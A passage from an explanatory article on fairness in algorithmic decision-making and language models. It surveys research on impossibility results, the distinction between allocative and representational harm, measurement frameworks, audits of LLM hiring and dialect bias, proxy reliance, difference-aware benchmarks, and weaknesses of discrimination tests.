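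After ending the project, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. A data scientist who had worked on the model said that going back was also a decision, since nobody had corrected the caseworkers' bias. The council member Anke van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not think that was a reason to automate it.

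The case is stronger evidence for the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose than for abandoning prediction altogether. The city had to show that its model worked, tested it on a limited number of people, and stopped when it couldn't show this. One failed model doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, questioned the goal, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out might get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

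## Do these ideas carry over to language models?

The group criteria suit a lender because a lender makes one kind of decision, can observe one kind of outcome, and knows who applied. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text to continue the text a person gives them. The same model may rank job applicants, edit an email and explain how to roast coffee. Editing an email doesn't approve or refuse anyone, and no later event shows whether the edit was correct. The relevant group could be that of the sender, the recipient or someone the email mentions. So nobody can fill in a confusion table for the model as a whole.

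### One model, many uses

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues went through the field's definitions of fairness one by one and concluded that a general-purpose model can't satisfy them across all its uses.

Fairness through unawareness requires removing the protected attribute, which in a table of borrowers means deleting a column. Text has no such column. One of their examples is a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", the sentence no longer explains why her trip was easy. Removing explicit mentions wouldn't be enough either, because LLMs can guess an author's age, location and sex from posts on Reddit.

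Group fairness criteria are defined relative to a population. The developer of a court tool can adjust it to one county's defendants, but it may then be unfair in the next county, and Lechner and colleagues showed in 2021 that no useful model can be fair on every population. An LLM's developer has no single population to adjust it to. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are for a given task, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of the task. Researchers struggle to agree on either for a single task, and an LLM would need them for every task it performs.

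Fair representations keep useful information and remove whatever reveals the protected attribute, which is hard to do with language. Language systems store words as lists of numbers called embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that embeddings learned from Google News placed "computer programmer" towards the male end of a gender scale and "homemaker" towards the female end. They adjusted the embeddings so that such words no longer differed on that scale, but Gonen and Goldberg later showed that this mostly hid the bias, because words stereotyped as the same gender still had similar embeddings. A lender may want a model that ignores sex, but removing all trace of it would make the model worse at other tasks, such as answering a doctor's question about a pregnant patient.

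Some fairness criteria protect the people who produce content. For example, a search engine can divide its visitors fairly among San Francisco's coffee shops. But if an LLM uses several websites to explain how to roast coffee, those sites may get no visitors, and then a criterion for dividing visitors fairly can't be applied.

Combining fair models doesn't guarantee a fair system. Suppose two screening models each pass half of group A and half of group B. In group A they pass the same people, while in group B their choices are unrelated. An employer that requires candidates to pass both will accept 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

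Anthis and colleagues want developers to disclose how people actually use their models, and they want researchers to work with the people affected to test models in particular settings. Nobody could test every setting by hand, so they suggest using AI to simulate users and grade answers, though a grading model may overlook the same problems as the model it grades.

Their argument is less rigorous than the theorems about COMPAS because they didn't develop it mathematically, and they leave open how close a model could come to satisfying the criteria in practice. It also barely applies to narrow uses. For example, an employer that uses an LLM only to shortlist applicants makes one decision about a known pool, so it can still compare selection rates.

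### Two kinds of harm

Many uses of language models involve no loan or job but can still harm people. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as credit or a job. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. A search engine that shows degrading results for a group's name does representational harm even if nobody loses a job.

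In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used this distinction to sort 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. They compared the harm in each paper's stated motivation with the harm its technique measured or reduced. The table leaves out 20 surveys and similar papers, and a paper can count in several rows.

| | Papers giving this reason | Papers with a technique for it |
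|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The first row shows the largest mismatch. Many papers warned that stereotypes in embeddings might affect CV screening, but measured only the embeddings. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason, and often treated bias simply as a cause of inaccurate predictions.

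Papers also used "racial bias" for different things. In some, it meant that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words. In others, it meant that software for detecting abuse rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how a system portrays people, while the second can silence the people who write the tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, to treat representational harm as serious in its own right, and to learn from the communities affected. They also wanted the field to draw on research about language and social status. One study they cite shows why that matters. People labelling tweets were significantly less likely to call African American English offensive when researchers had told them about the dialect. A model trained on labels from people who hadn't been told would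 learn to make the same mistake.

### From a vague worry to a measurement

Even a clearly stated harm is hard to measure. Barocas and 19 co-authors, most of them at Microsoft, took up this problem in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that social scientists have spent decades measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. They borrow a framework with four levels, illustrated here by text that demeans social groups:

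1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. It might cover women, people over 40 and disabled people, and count particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. The instruments are the tools for applying that definition, such as instructions for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts.
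4. The measurements are the resulting numbers. A reply that compares a group to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3.

Developers of AI tests often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, gave paid online workers only a general definition. The workers had to decide, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. An explicit definition allows people who can't read the code to object to what the definition includes or leaves out. In the example, disabled people might point out that it leaves out the condescending habit of calling them "inspirational".

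The researchers then need evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. They can check whether the scores agree with another good measure of demeaning text, and whether they differ from scores for text that is merely hostile. They should also consider how people will use the scores. If a company blocks every reply with a high score, it may block help for a disabled person writing about the abuse she has suffered.

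This framework makes clear whether two researchers disagree about the definition of "demeaning" or about how to apply it, which the papers in the 2020 survey often left unclear. But it adds work, and it can't settle which definition is right.

### Audits of hiring

Hiring is easier to audit because it involves a decision that researchers can observe. Economists have long tested employers by sending them applications that differ only in signs of race or sex. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted this method for *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic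 and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse district with a mostly white one.

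Hiding names and pronouns barely changed the gaps in selection rates between the real groups of applicants, and models could still infer race and sex from what remained. Name-swapping tests can therefore miss bias. A system that deleted names before rating anyone would pass such a test, yet could still penalise a group through other clues.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, ran a much larger audit. They invented candidates for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. Each CV stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. For every occupation, each of 29 models chose between the candidates in 400 pairs, or 70,800 choices per model.

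Twenty of the models had been through post-training, which is further training that teaches a text-continuing model to follow instructions and human preferences. These models picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in 100 when choosing between the two. They picked black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured black candidates, while the results for disability varied from model to model.

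The other nine models had not been through post-training, so the researchers could compare ten matched pairs. They report that post-training increased the effect of sex by 396%, race by 413% and disability by 152%. The starting effects were small, as the first column shows. The first two columns are calculated from those increases, and the last comes from an analysis of 169 experiments on human employers.

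| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Before post-training, the models hardly responded to anything in a CV. Post-training also increased the weight they gave to education, experience and skills by 235–352%. Relative to those qualifications, race and sex gained only a little influence, and disability lost some. The absolute growth in the influence of these traits still affects candidates, but much of it may come from the models learning to respond to CVs at all.

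To explain why disability fares worst, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined Olmo 3, the one model family whose training data are fully public. Among 110,295 post-training examples about safety, those that argued for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This shortage is a plausible cause, but they didn't change the data and retrain a model to test it.

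### Why other audits find the opposite

Other researchers have found strong bias against black people. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Some of the texts had the same meaning in both dialects.

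Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, its top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the hidden stereotypes were worse than any recorded in experiments with Americans, and closest to those from 1933. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard grammar explained the results.

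| Audit | Sign of group membership | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names, pronouns and similar details | Rate a full job application | Women and racial minorities |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | A direct statement | Choose between two full CVs | Women, black candidates and people without a disability |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Judge a person from a short text | Writers of standard English |

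These results can all be true of the same model. Post-training gives a model many examples of how to treat a named group, but perhaps few in which dialect is the only clue to race. This would explain why Hofmann and colleagues found the widest gap between open and hidden stereotypes in models trained on human feedback. Such a model might favour a CV labelled "Black" and mark down a cover letter written in African American English. Few real CVs state race, so an employer can't assume that the favourable result applies to its applicants.

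The word used for a group can affect how a language model treats it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models treated information as more trustworthy when it came from a black source. But among several terms for the same group, a model treated only *afrodescendiente*, Spanish for a person of African descent, as a sensitive trait.

The way group membership is signaled isn't the whole explanation, though. *What's in a Name?* (2024), by Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, also varied names, but Gaebler and colleagues list it among the studies that found disparities in the opposite direction from theirs. They think results depend on the task and the people being judged. Naming a group doesn't always help it, either. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), bias against African American English grew when the researchers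 told models which dialect they were reading. An audit therefore provides good evidence about the setting it imitates, but only weak evidence about others.

### How much should a model rely on a proxy?

All these audits change a sign of group membership and check whether the answer changes. Any change is suspicious when the sign is a name, but it may be reasonable when the sign is a neighbourhood or an occupation, since either can be relevant to a patient's health. In lending, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes complex proxies as probably essential for predicting repayment when creditworthiness differs between groups.

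Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, propose measuring how much a model relies on a proxy and comparing that with how much the evidence supports. They invented patients whose records contained some fields that always predicted illness and others, the proxies, that varied with a hidden group. A model chose which of two patients should have priority. The researchers then gave one patient the proxy values that the same patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else alone. Reliance is the resulting change in the patient's chance of being chosen:

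reliance = P(chosen | proxies from group 1) − P(chosen | proxies from group 0),

averaged over 99 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same 80 examples that the language model saw.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the statistical model's reliance on them was zero on average, compared with about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then made the proxies informative, until the statistical model's reliance reached 23 points. The language models barely adjusted. DeepSeek's reliance was 21 points, about what the proxies now justified. An ordinary audit would have reported nearly the same bias for DeepSeek in both cases, although its reliance was almost entirely unjustified only when the proxies predicted nothing.

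Part of the problem was how the fields were labelled. Qwen's reliance on a useless proxy was 27 points when the researchers labelled its values "level 1" to "level 4", and fell to 10 when they used arbitrary two-letter codes instead. The model seems to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need. Income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores have the same form, and both often correlate with race. Accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because models could rank patients about equally well while relying on the proxies to very different degrees.

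The main experiments used simulated patients. With real hospital records, changing patients' insurance and admission categories moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. "Warranted" also has only a statistical meaning here. The hospital tool that predicted cost relied on its inputs about as much as they helped predict cost, so it might pass this test, and an auditor would still have to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

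### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. The American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may require its director to be Jewish. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring such differences.

They wrote eight new tests with 2,000 questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half the questions. Four tests concern facts, such as law or religious statistics. The other four depend on values, such as whether an insult does more harm when it matches a stereotype about the group it targets.

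Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly separates groups in the second 1,000 questions. If a model picks the correct group 600 times and wrongly separates groups 200 times, its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

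Of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on two popular older tests. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. DiscrimEval, which Anthropic researchers published in 2023, checks whether decisions change with a person's age, sex or race. Both models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on these tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it after this instruction.

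These runs date from late 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models, but they do show that a model can score well on the older tests and still make a different kind of error. The tests based on facts are more convincing than the others. One of the others treats supporting extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups as the correct answer, which many people, and now the US government, would dispute. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

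### What a bias test can miss

Discrimination law focuses on whether people lose jobs or loans, while most tests of language models examine text. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) used four experiments to show how a model can pass such a test and still contribute to discrimination.

In the first, language models summarised CVs for a hiring manager. The researchers made 250 CVs for a social work job and gave each one a typically white, black, Asian or Hispanic name in turn. They scored the summaries by ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Each of the five models scored almost equally across the groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest, so a company might well have chosen it. But when another language model acted as the manager and read Llama's summaries, it invited white candidates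 at a rate about 5% higher than black or Hispanic candidates with identical CVs.

Two summaries from another of the models show how this can happen. The Hispanic candidate's summary scored better on ROUGE than the white candidate's, 0.42 against 0.33, but it was about a quarter shorter and less positive in tone. Only the white candidate got an interview. In a comparison of tone, length and mentions of relevant qualities, Gemma-2-2B was fairer than Llama. Its summaries also led to a smaller gap in interviews, so it could have been a less discriminatory alternative. The manager was simulated, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

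The second experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. The EU AI Act requires such testing for the most powerful general-purpose models. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 provocative questions each, and used them to test four chatbots for abuse of women. Llama3-8B was clearly the worst across all seven sets combined, but looked the best on the questions that Mistral-7B wrote. A developer could, deliberately or not, pick the set that makes its model look good. This is a form of D-hacking, which can also distort searches for less discriminatory lending models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, applies the concern about valid measurement to such comparisons.

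Model rankings also changed with the length of a conversation. Gemma-2-9B seemed less likely than the smaller Gemma-2-2B to produce abuse of gay people when the provocative question came first, but more likely to do so after a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health.

In the last experiment, users could change the model's behaviour themselves through the guidance scale, a setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 that controls how strongly a picture follows the written request. At a value of 3, its pictures of white, black, Asian and Latina women were about equally sexualised. From 7 upwards, the pictures of Latina women were far more sexualised than the others. A developer who tested only the low setting would have missed this, and it is unclear who should have to test other values. The ruling that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent suggests that some responsibility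 may fall on the developer, but that case concerns hiring, and American discrimination law doesn't traditionally cover demeaning pictures.
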